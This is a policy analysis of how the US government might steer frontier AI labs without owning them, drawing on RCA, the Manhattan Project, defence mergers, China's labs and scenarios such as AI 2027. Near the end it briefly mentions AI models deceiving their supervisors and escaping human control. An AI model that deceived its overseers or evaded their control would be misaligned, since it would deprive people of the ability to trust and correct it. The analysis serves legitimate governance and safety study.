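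Congress could require the accord's audits by law, require labs to report incidents, or set up a pre-release review with public criteria and deadlines. It could also let courts review export control decisions that cut off access to a model, which courts mostly can't do now. Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so the bills would probably need Republican support.

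Incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start, because Clayton's Force is already considering it. Anthropic has asked for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier labs. Such a law would increase the state's formal power over every lab, since none could lawfully refuse, but it could reduce the president's freedom to treat labs differently. But if Congress made the 30-day review compulsory, kept the benchmarks secret and allowed no appeal, it would give the president permanent legal authority for the kind of control he exercised informally in June.

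## What indirect state control has produced in other industries and in China

Most of the levers described so far are too new for their effects on the structure of the AI industry to be clear, so older cases are more informative. American officials steered private companies in radio, nuclear weapons and aerospace without owning them, and the Chinese government does something similar with the country's AI labs today. Four cases can't establish a general law, but they give some idea of whether state steering tends to leave an industry with one company, a few or many.

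### RCA, a company the Navy wanted

At the end of the First World War, General Electric (GE) made the best long-distance radio transmitter in the world, the Alexanderson alternator. The British Marconi company, whose American subsidiary dominated commercial radio in the United States, offered GE about $3 million for 24 of them. The US Navy feared that the sale would give Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea cables, a monopoly on radio.

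*The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of a history of naval electronics, describes how the Navy persuaded GE not to sell its alternator to Marconi. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, asked GE to consult the department before agreeing to anything. In April 1919 Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met GE's directors and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson was personally interested. The directors broke off the talks with Marconi, although GE had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and had no other buyer.

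The Navy then helped GE plan a company that would use the machine. Under a draft agreement, the Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly on low-frequency radio. But Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who preferred government ownership, wouldn't sign before consulting the cabinet and Congress. GE went ahead without the agreement. It bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi, who feared that Congress might act against foreign-owned stations, and set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919.

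Only US citizens could be directors or officers of RCA, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of its stock. The board invited President Wilson to send a naval officer to its meetings to present the government's views. That officer, Bullard, attended 29 of 32 meetings, but RCA's directors and managers made the decisions.

Before RCA was formed, several American companies held radio patents, but none had enough of them to build a complete system. The Navy pressed GE and the telephone company AT&T to share theirs, which they did in July 1920. Westinghouse tried to compete, but RCA had already secured the transatlantic business, and Westinghouse joined RCA a year later. RCA now had a near-monopoly on American transatlantic radio. The Navy supported a competitor in the Pacific, the Federal Telegraph Company, but by September 1922 RCA owned 70 percent of the venture that was to build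 Federal's stations in China.

The Navy soon regretted how much power RCA had. The company refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival operators, or to shipowners who didn't also use its equipment or maintenance service. In January 1921 Hooper complained that RCA's staff were starting to dictate the details of the Navy's equipment. That December he told a senator that monopoly was "a very bad thing", although he had still thought a monopoly necessary when Westinghouse was negotiating to join. Howeth was a Navy captain and plainly sympathizes with Hooper, but he bases this account on letters and memos from the time.

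Then radio became a consumer product. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 the next year, many from new manufacturers that RCA tried and failed to stop with patent suits. The Commerce Department gradually took over radio policy. The Navy had helped create RCA as a single favoured company, but lost most of its influence over the company within about three years.

### The Manhattan Project's contractors

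The Army commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but relied on companies and universities for much of the work. There was no nuclear industry to reorganize. In the autumn of 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plants that would make plutonium.

DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and thought the odds of regular production by 1945 were poor. Groves told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. It accepted in December, on terms that the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes:

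- The government paid DuPont's costs and protected it against losses and liabilities.
- DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the previous war, and it didn't want anyone to accuse it of profiteering again.
- The government got all the patents.
- DuPont controlled the design, construction and operation of the plants, with the university scientists in a subordinate role.

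So the government decided what DuPont would make but left the methods to the company. DuPont could also leave, and it did so in 1946, after asking Groves in September 1945 to find another operator for the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. The secretary of war had pleaded with it to stay. By 1950, when the government wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, General Electric was running Hanford. DuPont agreed to take on the reactors only if it had full responsibility for them and President Truman confirmed in writing that national security required them. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that its fee was again one dollar.

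Congress kept the contractor model after the war. At Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the bomb, the government owned the site and equipment while the University of California supplied the employees and managers. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*, 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories work this way. The government itself runs the other one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to a list published by the laboratory directors' council (NLDC, 2021).

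According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs the laboratory from day to day. Many of the contracts begin with five years and allow up to 15 more for good performance, after which the department can choose another operator and keep the equipment in place. It doesn't always use this power. Battelle, a non-profit research organization, won the contract for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in 1965, and the department later extended it to 2022 without ever having held a competition for it.

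During the Second World War, the American nuclear weapons program was close to a *merged national project*, with company and university staff working under military command. Afterwards the government remained the only lawful American customer for nuclear weapons and owned the main laboratories. Government control still left room for some competition. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons design laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give Los Alamos a rival.

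### The defence industry's fall from 51 firms to five

After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest contractors to a dinner that the industry later called the Last Supper. They warned that fewer than half the companies would survive the coming budget cuts. They also said that each part of the market would support at most two suppliers, down from five or six (Kitfield, 1998, *The End of Merger Mania*), but they didn't order anyone to merge.

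The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence, which sell directly to the government, fell from 51 to five in the 1990s. The survivors were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) also counts the suppliers of particular weapons:

| Product | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
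|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

It is hard to say how much of this the Pentagon's encouragement caused. Defence spending had been falling for five years before the dinner, and companies were already merging and selling off divisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*.

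The most controversial lever was a rule the Pentagon adopted in July 1993, after the heads of four large contractors had pressed Perry. It let merged companies charge their restructuring costs to contracts they had taken over from another firm, provided that the expected savings were larger. Brookings' *Merger Mania* complained that the Pentagon's leaders were fleecing taxpayers. Cooper (1997), in *Defense Industry Restructuring*, testified for the government's auditors that the new rule accounted for only $18 million of the $179.2 million in restructuring costs the Pentagon had paid by September 1996. That is too little to explain why dozens of contractors disappeared, though Cooper added that the rule's share of the costs might be different for later mergers.

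The budget cuts are a better explanation for the mergers. The Department of Defense cites a study that found mergers and acquisitions worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defence spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year when it was growing after the 11 September attacks. A company that lost one of the few remaining programmes often couldn't afford to keep its engineers until the next one.

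Defense companies chose whom to merge with, but officials could block the mergers. In March 1998, *Defense Industry Consolidation* (Cooper, 1998) counted the merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as already complete. The Justice Department sued to stop it later that month, and the companies abandoned the merger in July.

By 2022 the Pentagon depended on so few suppliers that it wanted stricter reviews of further mergers among them. It still decided which weapons to buy, but some contractors had used their rights over designs and technical data to make it hard for the department to switch suppliers. Studies hadn't found a strong link between the earlier mergers and higher prices, so the main harm may have been that the Pentagon had less choice.

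### China's labs

Chinese officials have much more power over companies than American officials do, but they haven't merged the country's AI developers into one. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI compete with each other and with the model teams at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize labs because it can already influence them through data rules, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

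Some of this influence comes through tiny shareholdings. In 2021, Reuters reported that a state-backed company had bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Such a stake, usually called a special management share, works much like a golden share. State investors took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both companies run large media platforms, so officials may have wanted these shares mainly to control what people read and watch.

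The Communist Party also has committees inside private companies. Its constitution requires a party organization wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires the employer to accommodate that organization's activities. In a state-owned company, managers normally bring major decisions to the party committee first. In a private company, the committee's formal role is to guide and supervise, and outsiders rarely learn how much it influences managers' decisions.

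State investment funds are a newer means of control. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding, including 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* cites reports that Tencent and the other commercial investors got no votes and can't sell for five years, while the National AI Industry Investment Fund got votes and can sell at any time. stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* notes that Reuters couldn't independently verify these terms.

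If the terms are right, the fund put in about 1 billion yuan, which buys roughly a quarter of 1 percent of DeepSeek at its valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang controlled about 84 percent of the company before the round, so he can always outvote the fund. The fund's vote probably matters more as a source of information and a sign of official interest than as a means of control. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, which suggests that he still sets the research agenda.

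The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) compares the DeepSeek investment with the American talks about stakes in the labs, and calls China's approach to such investment systematic. The state also invests in other companies. Chen's *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) describes how state-backed investment has reshaped the funding of technology companies. This investment has partly replaced foreign money. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023.

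Wang compares the policy to China's earlier support for solar panels and electric cars, when the state also used its capital to build up industries it considered priorities. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. She thinks this is more likely a sign of industrial policy than of a coming market correction. Most of the companies were probably small, so their closures are weak evidence about competition between the leading labs, but they do suggest that Beijing is willing to let weak firms fail.

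The agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. Officials can therefore decide who gets public computing power, and on what terms, while the labs remain separate companies.

State control over staff is harder to prove. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely and that the lab's parent company was holding their passports. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this or the company was protecting its secrets. Researchers can still change jobs inside China. CIW names DeepSeek researchers who left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and describes the funding round as mainly an attempt to keep the rest.

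Across the six control rights, the party-state's position in 2026 looked roughly like this:

| Control right | What the party-state decides | What the lab decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | It can restrict access, but has little hold on a model once the lab has published the weights | Whether to publish weights, and which customers to pursue |
| For what | Political limits on what public services may say | Commercial uses within those limits |
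| What the lab trains | No known general approval of training runs, though officials try to influence which chips labs use | Research aims and methods |
| Who works on it | Reported limits on foreign travel | Hiring and pay |
| When it releases a model | Public chatbots have to pass a security assessment and register first | When to submit a model, and whether to launch it after approval |
| Who receives the profit | Taxes, and returns on state investments | How to divide the rest among founders, staff and investors |

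The Chinese government has the most control over the public release of AI models and their political content. Its influence on training is weaker and sometimes fails. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and that the lab had returned to Nvidia's for training after technical problems.

The test of refusal is difficult to apply here because Chinese companies seldom refuse in public. They have good reason to be careful. In 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, criticized Chinese regulators. Shortly afterward, they halted the company's stock market listing, two days before trading was due to begin. A lab may therefore do what officials want before being asked.

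China is the clearest current example of *several labs under state direction*, although officials direct some decisions much more than others. According to The Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use models from American labs. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has a reason to limit its control, because a lab that lost its best researchers or had to answer to a slow bureaucracy could fall behind. It predicts harsher measures if one lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a war or a serious AI incident made tighter control worth that risk.

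### What still applies when the government is a small customer

In the American cases, the government bought a large part of what the industry made or paid for the work directly. The Navy was the largest single American user of radio in radio's early decades (Howeth 1963, *The Navy and the Patent Situation*), and the Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon. But frontier labs sell to businesses and consumers all over the world. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth less than 1 percent of its annual revenue.

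The mechanism behind the defence mergers therefore wouldn't work on AI labs. If the Pentagon halved its AI spending, no leading lab would have to merge. A collapse in private investment might force some to, but officials couldn't cause one by changing a procurement budget.

The contractor model would be hard to copy too. DuPont ran plants that the government had paid for, while private investors finance most of the labs' data centres. General Electric could take over Hanford because the reactors already worked, but if a new operator took over a frontier lab's computers without its researchers, rivals could overtake its model within months.

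Radio is the best of the American comparisons because it became a consumer business. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that state action can strengthen AI companies as well as constrain them, for example through protection from antitrust law or priority access to chips and energy. Such support can backfire on the state, as it did when the Navy helped build up RCA to serve national policy and RCA then used its position against the Navy. The leading labs have far more private revenue than RCA had in 1919, so influence that officials gain by doing a lab favours may fade even faster. A legal power over releases or exports would probably last longer, since it doesn't depend on the lab's gratitude or its need for government money.

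Officials can also become dependent on a supplier when they are a minor customer, if few companies make what they want. RCA controlled the sale of vacuum tubes, and the Pentagon found Claude difficult to replace in 2026 despite having three other large labs under contract. A policy that left fewer frontier labs would increase this dependence.

The number of companies seems to have depended more on how the state distributed its support than on how much control it had. The Navy backed one company, RCA, which became close to a monopoly. The Pentagon had less money for all its suppliers, and they merged. Beijing controls its labs more tightly than the Navy ever controlled RCA, but it funds many firms and still has several strong competitors. This pattern doesn't require the government to be the main buyer, so it could hold for American labs too.

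China is weaker evidence of how firmly Washington could direct American AI labs. Chinese labs resemble OpenAI and Anthropic more closely than DuPont did, because they sell to private customers and compete abroad. But Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon and win in one court while keeping its usage limits, and DeepSeek has no comparable way to resist Beijing. American officials who tried to copy the Chinese controls would have to defend them before judges and in Congress.

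## Which form of centralization the levers produce by default

The older cases don't settle whether the United States will end up with one frontier lab or several, and writers who have made predictions disagree. Some expect several private labs to continue under closer government control, while others expect the labs to merge into one national project.

### Several labs or one project

Cheng and Katzke argue that combined levers make a takeover unnecessary, which implies that several labs will survive. In their account, the government mainly wants to keep a military and technological lead and to stop dangerous uses, and neither aim requires it to merge the companies.

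They also thought a takeover would be extremely difficult. They put private funding for AI at more than $1 trillion. Some labs belong to corporations that are worth more than $1 trillion each and have planned their businesses around the models. Trying to separate a lab from such a corporation would hurt share prices, provoke lawsuits, and go against decades of American preference for private competition.

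Three invented scenarios illustrate the idea. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top researchers, and Washington responds with fairly mild controls. In the second, China builds swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, and the US government draws the labs into its defence programmes. In the third, a biotech start-up finds a technique in 2035 that makes it easy to design targeted viruses. Even then, the government takes over only that start-up, by buying it, though it also bans similar private research.

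The Cairo Review makes a similar prediction, in which the government gains control in stages. It first gets to see what the labs are doing, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then brings selected models into classified work and gives labs priority for chips and power. It would seriously consider outright nationalization only if these stages failed or a crisis intervened.

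Aschenbrenner's prediction of a merged project, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve until scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close, with superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) soon after.
2. Something frightens Washington. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon or hack critical systems, or officials might discover that China has infiltrated the labs.
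3. The labs merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government under defence contracts. Congress provides trillions of dollars.
4. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

He thinks this will happen because private companies can't defend themselves against a determined Chinese espionage effort, and because competition would push them to race through the most dangerous period. If a single project had worrying test results, it could delay its next training run by three months without losing ground to an American rival. He also expects AI to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and doubts that officials would let a chief executive command it.

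The idea has some official support. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, and that the stakes are too high to leave things as they are.

The two predictions have more in common than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to employ the researchers or own the companies, and he says its relationship with them might resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cheng and Katzke could accept most of that, but they disagree with him mainly about whether separate labs will keep training rival models.

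Governments usually don't centralize the technologies their armies depend on, which is one reason to doubt a merger. Every tank factory needs electricity, but the United States never put the electricity industry into a secret project. It kept the last few steps of weapons production secret and bought the rest from ordinary companies. If a frontier model is a general input like electricity, the military can do the same by adapting a commercial model inside a classified network, as it did with Claude. The comparison works less well for a model like Mythos, whose hacking skills are dangerous even before the military adapts it.

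### What an alarmed government would do

Cheng and Katzke treat AI as a fairly normal industry, which is an obvious weakness in their argument. If the president and Congress believed that superintelligence was a year away and could decide a war, they probably wouldn't let share prices or lawsuits stop them from taking over the labs. Truman lost the steel case because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure, but a frightened Congress could authorize one within days.

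This seems right about the obstacles. But alarm would give officials a reason to want more control, and they could get much of it by directing the labs separately. The main things a merger would add are pooled chips for a larger training run, fewer sites to guard, and an end to the race between American companies. It would also disrupt the labs' work, because they would have to reorganize and would probably lose some of their best researchers just when officials thought every month mattered. So anyone who predicts a merger has to explain why officials would think they needed those three things badly enough to accept the disruption.

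The third of these is probably the best argument for merging. The government can send guards and counterintelligence officers to five labs, though this would cost more than sending them to one. Stopping five labs from racing one another would be much harder, unless the government could limit their training runs or get them all to join an agreement under the Defense Production Act.

The labs are more likely to stay separate, at least at first, because officials who now think about AI mainly as a cyber or export problem may take several years to start worrying about superintelligence. In the meantime, they will use the levers they have. Officials will have less reason to merge the labs later if those levers work, and more if they fail.

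Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more sceptical of gradual control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks the current course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. They say they have seen no credible story in which light regulation of private labs remains stable, because governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily and economically important. They may well be right, but it doesn't follow that a merger comes next. Their four scenarios are an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI development. They include no separate scenario for rival private labs under strong state direction, so light regulation could break down without leading to any of the other three.

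### How one company could end up with most of the chips

A month-by-month scenario called *AI 2027* describes a different route, in which the state favours the leading lab. The scenario calls this company OpenBrain.

In May 2027, OpenBrain's Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathize with AI safety. This does the company little harm, because AI already does most of its research. In July the trailing American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on its side.

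By August the White House fears losing its lead over China and draws up a contingency plan to use the DPA, if necessary, to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. American companies hold 70 percent in the scenario, so OpenBrain's share of the American total would rise from 29 to 71 percent.

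OpenBrain would still be a company, but a favoured company would differ little from a national project. In one ending of AI 2027, the superintelligence answers to a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials.

The plan has legal problems because the president no longer has a general power to requisition property and would have to rely on the DPA's little-used allocation power. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this might allow something close to a ban on frontier training outside a government project, because the project could take all the compute that other labs would need. She adds that whether this would work is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

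The scenario also assumes a clear leader. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a variation written after another year of close competition, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. Taking a company's data centres is harder to justify if that company might be in the lead by the time the chips are transferred. *AI 2027* also has China commit almost all its computing power to one company, but in late 2026 Chinese labs were still competing with each other.

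jhallard doubts that the government would choose the leader at all. He expects the favoured lab to be one that is willing to cooperate but behind the frontier, because officials can measure compliance more easily than they can judge which lab will have the best model in six months. Once its competitors had left the market, the favoured lab would have less reason to improve quickly, and the American lead over China would shrink.

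### Why the levers don't lead to an allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the most detailed proposal for an allied project. He suggests that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies jointly build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. His template is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. Allies share the costs in return for technology and work for their own companies.

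He describes five phases:

1. The countries agree on funding, a site and private partners, and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model as a pilot.
3. If the pilot goes well, they pay for a larger cluster and another model.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. Chip makers might sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership for a time.
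5. The partnership becomes the place where rivals such as China can check that everyone is keeping to an arms control agreement.

The United States would have reasons to take part. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity for industry. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to start their own project if the United States shut them out, though he admits the threat would be weak because several of them rely on American military protection.

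Belfield's cost argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024. He expected frontier clusters to become so expensive that a company would have to risk its future on one, which would make allied money attractive. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of the country's GDP. These companies are paying for the infrastructure that he thought governments might have to share.

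None of the American levers would create such a partnership by itself. A clearance normally requires citizenship, and an export control treats a British lab or customer as foreign. The letter that took Fable 5 offline barred allies' citizens along with everyone else. In *AI 2027*, Britain's AI testing body has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but it learns nothing about the new ones because OpenBrain uses them only internally. An allied project would need a treaty or a similar agreement, and the president would have to give up some of the control that the national levers let him keep.

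Belfield thinks the most likely arrangement is one in which the US government decides and consults its allies, who can leave if they don't like the result. That would be closer to a merged national project with foreign partners than to an allied project in which several governments decide together.

Aschenbrenner suggests a pact like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without mutual consent. The precedent is discouraging because, as Belfield notes, Britain and Canada gave their research and some of their scientists to the American project, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

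### Which way each lever pushes

The ratings below are judgements about what each lever would tend to do if officials used it heavily. "Depends" means the effect depends on whether officials treat the labs alike.

| Lever | Several labs | One favoured company | Merged project | Allied project | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts with several labs | For | Against | Against | Little effect | Every lab keeps some government business, and the Pentagon can switch between them |
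| Exclusion of a supplier | Against | For | Little effect | Little effect | Rivals can take the excluded lab's customers |
| Security clearances | Against | For | For | Against | Small labs struggle with the cost, cleared staff can move to a secret site more easily, and most foreigners can't take part |
| Rated orders for models | For | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Officials can buy from each lab without combining them |
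| Allocation of computing power under the DPA | Against | For | For | Little effect | Officials could move chips to one lab or to a joint site |
| Protected agreements between competitors | For | Little effect | For | Little effect | Labs can cooperate without merging, but cooperation also makes a later merger easier |
| Export controls | Depends | Depends | Little effect | Against | A general rule affects every lab, while a letter to one lab helps its competitors |
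| Federal sites, power and data | Depends | Depends | For | Little effect | Officials can offer them to all labs or to one, and a large federal site could later host a joint project |
| Government shareholdings | Depends | Depends | Little effect | Little effect | Equal stakes give officials no favourite, but a single stake does |
| Common testing before release | For | Against | Little effect | Little effect | A common standard lets any lab that passes compete |

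Clearances favor large labs because the costs are fixed. Suppose secure buildings, vetting and guards cost a lab $200 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on security, but a lab with $1 billion would spend 20 percent and might give up. Mandatory testing could have a similar effect if it became expensive, even though every lab would take the same test.

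Antitrust protection could keep labs separate or encourage them to merge. If labs can legally share information about break-ins and dangerous test results, they have less need to merge for safety. If they also agree on the size of their training runs, they may see less reason to train separate models. The DPA's protection covers agreed actions and probably wouldn't cover a full merger, but the Justice Department could decide not to challenge one.

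Contracts and testing, the levers officials have used most, tend to preserve several labs. The Pentagon has signed contracts with four, and the Commerce Department tests models from at least five companies. Chatham House describes a similar trend across the defence industry, where governments' push for technology with both civilian and military uses has helped bring in a much more varied group of companies.

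The levers that favour a single lab have been used less. The Pentagon has excluded one leading American lab, and no president has reassigned a lab's computing power. That may change, and a rarely used lever could still have a large effect.

### An imaginary doubling of computing power

Computing power is probably the easiest resource for officials to steer towards one lab. Suppose Northlight has 40 percent of the computing capacity at American frontier labs, and two other imaginary labs have 35 and 25 percent. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of the shares, so it is 1 if one lab has everything and 0.333 if three labs have equal shares. Here it is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345.

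The total capacity then doubles. The result depends on who gets the new half:

| Who gets the new capacity | Northlight | Second lab | Third lab | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab gets a third | 36.7% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 0.336 |
| A fifth goes to Northlight and the rest follows existing shares | 46% | 31.5% | 22.5% | 0.361 |
| All of it goes to the third lab | 20% | 17.5% | 62.5% | 0.461 |
| All of it goes to Northlight | 70% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.536 |

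An equal split makes the industry slightly less concentrated than before. If everything goes to Northlight, the industry becomes more concentrated than one with two equal labs. In none of these cases does anyone buy a share in a lab or take away chips it already has.

The two extreme cases are unlikely, because private companies pay for most data centres and officials can influence only some of the sites, power and equipment. The second row, where officials direct only a fifth of the new capacity, is more realistic. The index barely changes at first, but after three doublings on the same terms, Northlight would have 56 percent of the capacity and the index would be 0.415. An administration could therefore create a dominant lab through a series of permits and priority orders without ever deciding to do so.

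But more chips don't guarantee a better model. jhallard points out that a lab can use new chips immediately but can't easily absorb a competitor's research methods, many of which exist only in the heads of the competitor's researchers. The third lab might still be behind even if it got all the new capacity.

### What could tip the outcome towards one project

War is the most obvious event that might lead a government to merge the labs. In peacetime, a few months of disruption might look too costly, but a government that feared losing a war might want every available chip in one training run. The Cairo Review lists a geopolitical shock (such as a Chinese breakthrough), a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, and military dependence on the labs as triggers for much tighter control, but it doesn't claim that any of them would lead to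 a merger. A war could also make officials reluctant to interfere with a lab whose models they were already using in combat.

A catastrophic incident might persuade Congress to act quickly. Aschenbrenner compares it to Covid, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks, after months in which few people took the threat seriously. This is good evidence that the government can move fast in an emergency, but not that it would merge the labs. In 2020 the government paid several competing companies to develop vaccines because nobody knew which vaccine would work. After an AI disaster, it might also restrict or stop frontier training, particularly if it blamed a lab.

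If one lab gained a large lead, the government would be more likely to favour that company than to create a merged project, because officials might not need to merge anything. jhallard describes how a lead can grow by itself, because better coding models help a lab's engineers build the next model faster. The government would then depend on one company and would probably try to direct it, either leaving the other labs to fall behind or taking their chips, as in *AI 2027*.

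The fourth possibility is a bailout. In August, Schneier and Sanders argued for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets rejected them. A crash could affect several labs at once, because investors who lost confidence in one would probably reconsider the others. If the government then guaranteed the debts of three labs, it might ask why it was paying for three similar models, and it would have enough power over the labs to insist that they merge. A bailout doesn't look close after Anthropic's stock market listing in November, but investors can change their minds quickly.

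All four events could become more likely to end in a merger as AI gradually takes over more of the research. A government that forces labs together now risks losing the people who know how to build the models, but that risk shrinks as AI does more of their work. jhallard thinks the government may get control by waiting until a handful of executives run a mostly automated lab. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches this point by June 2027, when its research would slow by only half if all its human researchers left.

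### Forecasts, and the most likely outcome

Aschenbrenner's forecast has the clearest dates. He wrote that by "late 26/27/28 it will be underway", meaning that the core research team would move to a secure location while a trillion-dollar cluster went up at record speed. He gave no probability and left room for the project to take almost any legal form, so it would be hard to tell whether he had been right. *AI 2027* gives a month for each event, but as part of a story rather than as separate forecasts.

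A more useful question is whether at least two of the labs at the frontier in December 2026 will be training frontier models only in a joint project under US government direction by 31 December 2028. Aschenbrenner's essay implies that they probably will, and Cheng and Katzke's implies that they probably won't.

As of December 2026, the period he predicted has only just begun. He was right that Washington would start to treat frontier models as a security matter at about this time. But the labs have not merged, and Congress has not provided trillions for a joint cluster. It has turned down even a far smaller request for the Energy Department's AI work.

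The most likely outcome through 2028 is *several labs under state direction*, because the main levers in use are compatible with competition, the labs have plenty of private money, and having several labs gives officials a choice of suppliers. A *single favoured company* is less likely but quite possible, since it could result from many small decisions or from one lab pulling ahead. A *merged national project* seems unlikely without a war, a disaster or a crash, and an *allied project* is the least likely. These forecasts are much less certain after 2028, when AI may do most of the labs' research.

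Some evidence already counts against the first of these judgements. In 2026 the government twice took severe action against Anthropic alone, as one would expect if officials were choosing between labs. Anthropic stayed at the frontier both times, partly because the harshest measures lasted only a few weeks.

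## What state control without ownership does to safety and to checks on power

If several labs survive under state direction, the president could decide a great deal about frontier AI without Congress voting on whether he should. One alternative is private control, where the labs decide what to train and release within ordinary law. The other is an openly legislated project, where Congress passes a statute that creates and funds a national AI programme and sets out who runs it.

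### What a government can add against misalignment

Misalignment is the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. A government can't solve this research problem by taking control of a lab, but it can give the researchers better conditions to work in.

State control can help prevent the theft of AI models. If China copied a lab's best model, the American lead would shrink, and the lab would feel less able to spend time on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a larger lead would let the United States slow down when AI reaches roughly human level and could first escape human control. It also argues that the government could protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them. A single project would have fewer systems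 to secure, but China would try harder to break into it.

A government can also collect information about failures. If a model deceives its supervisors, other labs need to know which training method led to the deception, but the lab responsible may prefer to keep quiet. An agency that received reports from every lab could share the lesson without naming the company. So far, officials have mostly asked for reports on hacking and jailbreaks, so they would need to broaden the reporting to cover failures like this.

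The most valuable addition would be the authority to slow every lab at once. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Anthropic, acting alone, moved the start of pretraining for its next advanced model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on its successors. The law that Amodei proposed on 30 November would make the wait 60 to 90 days.

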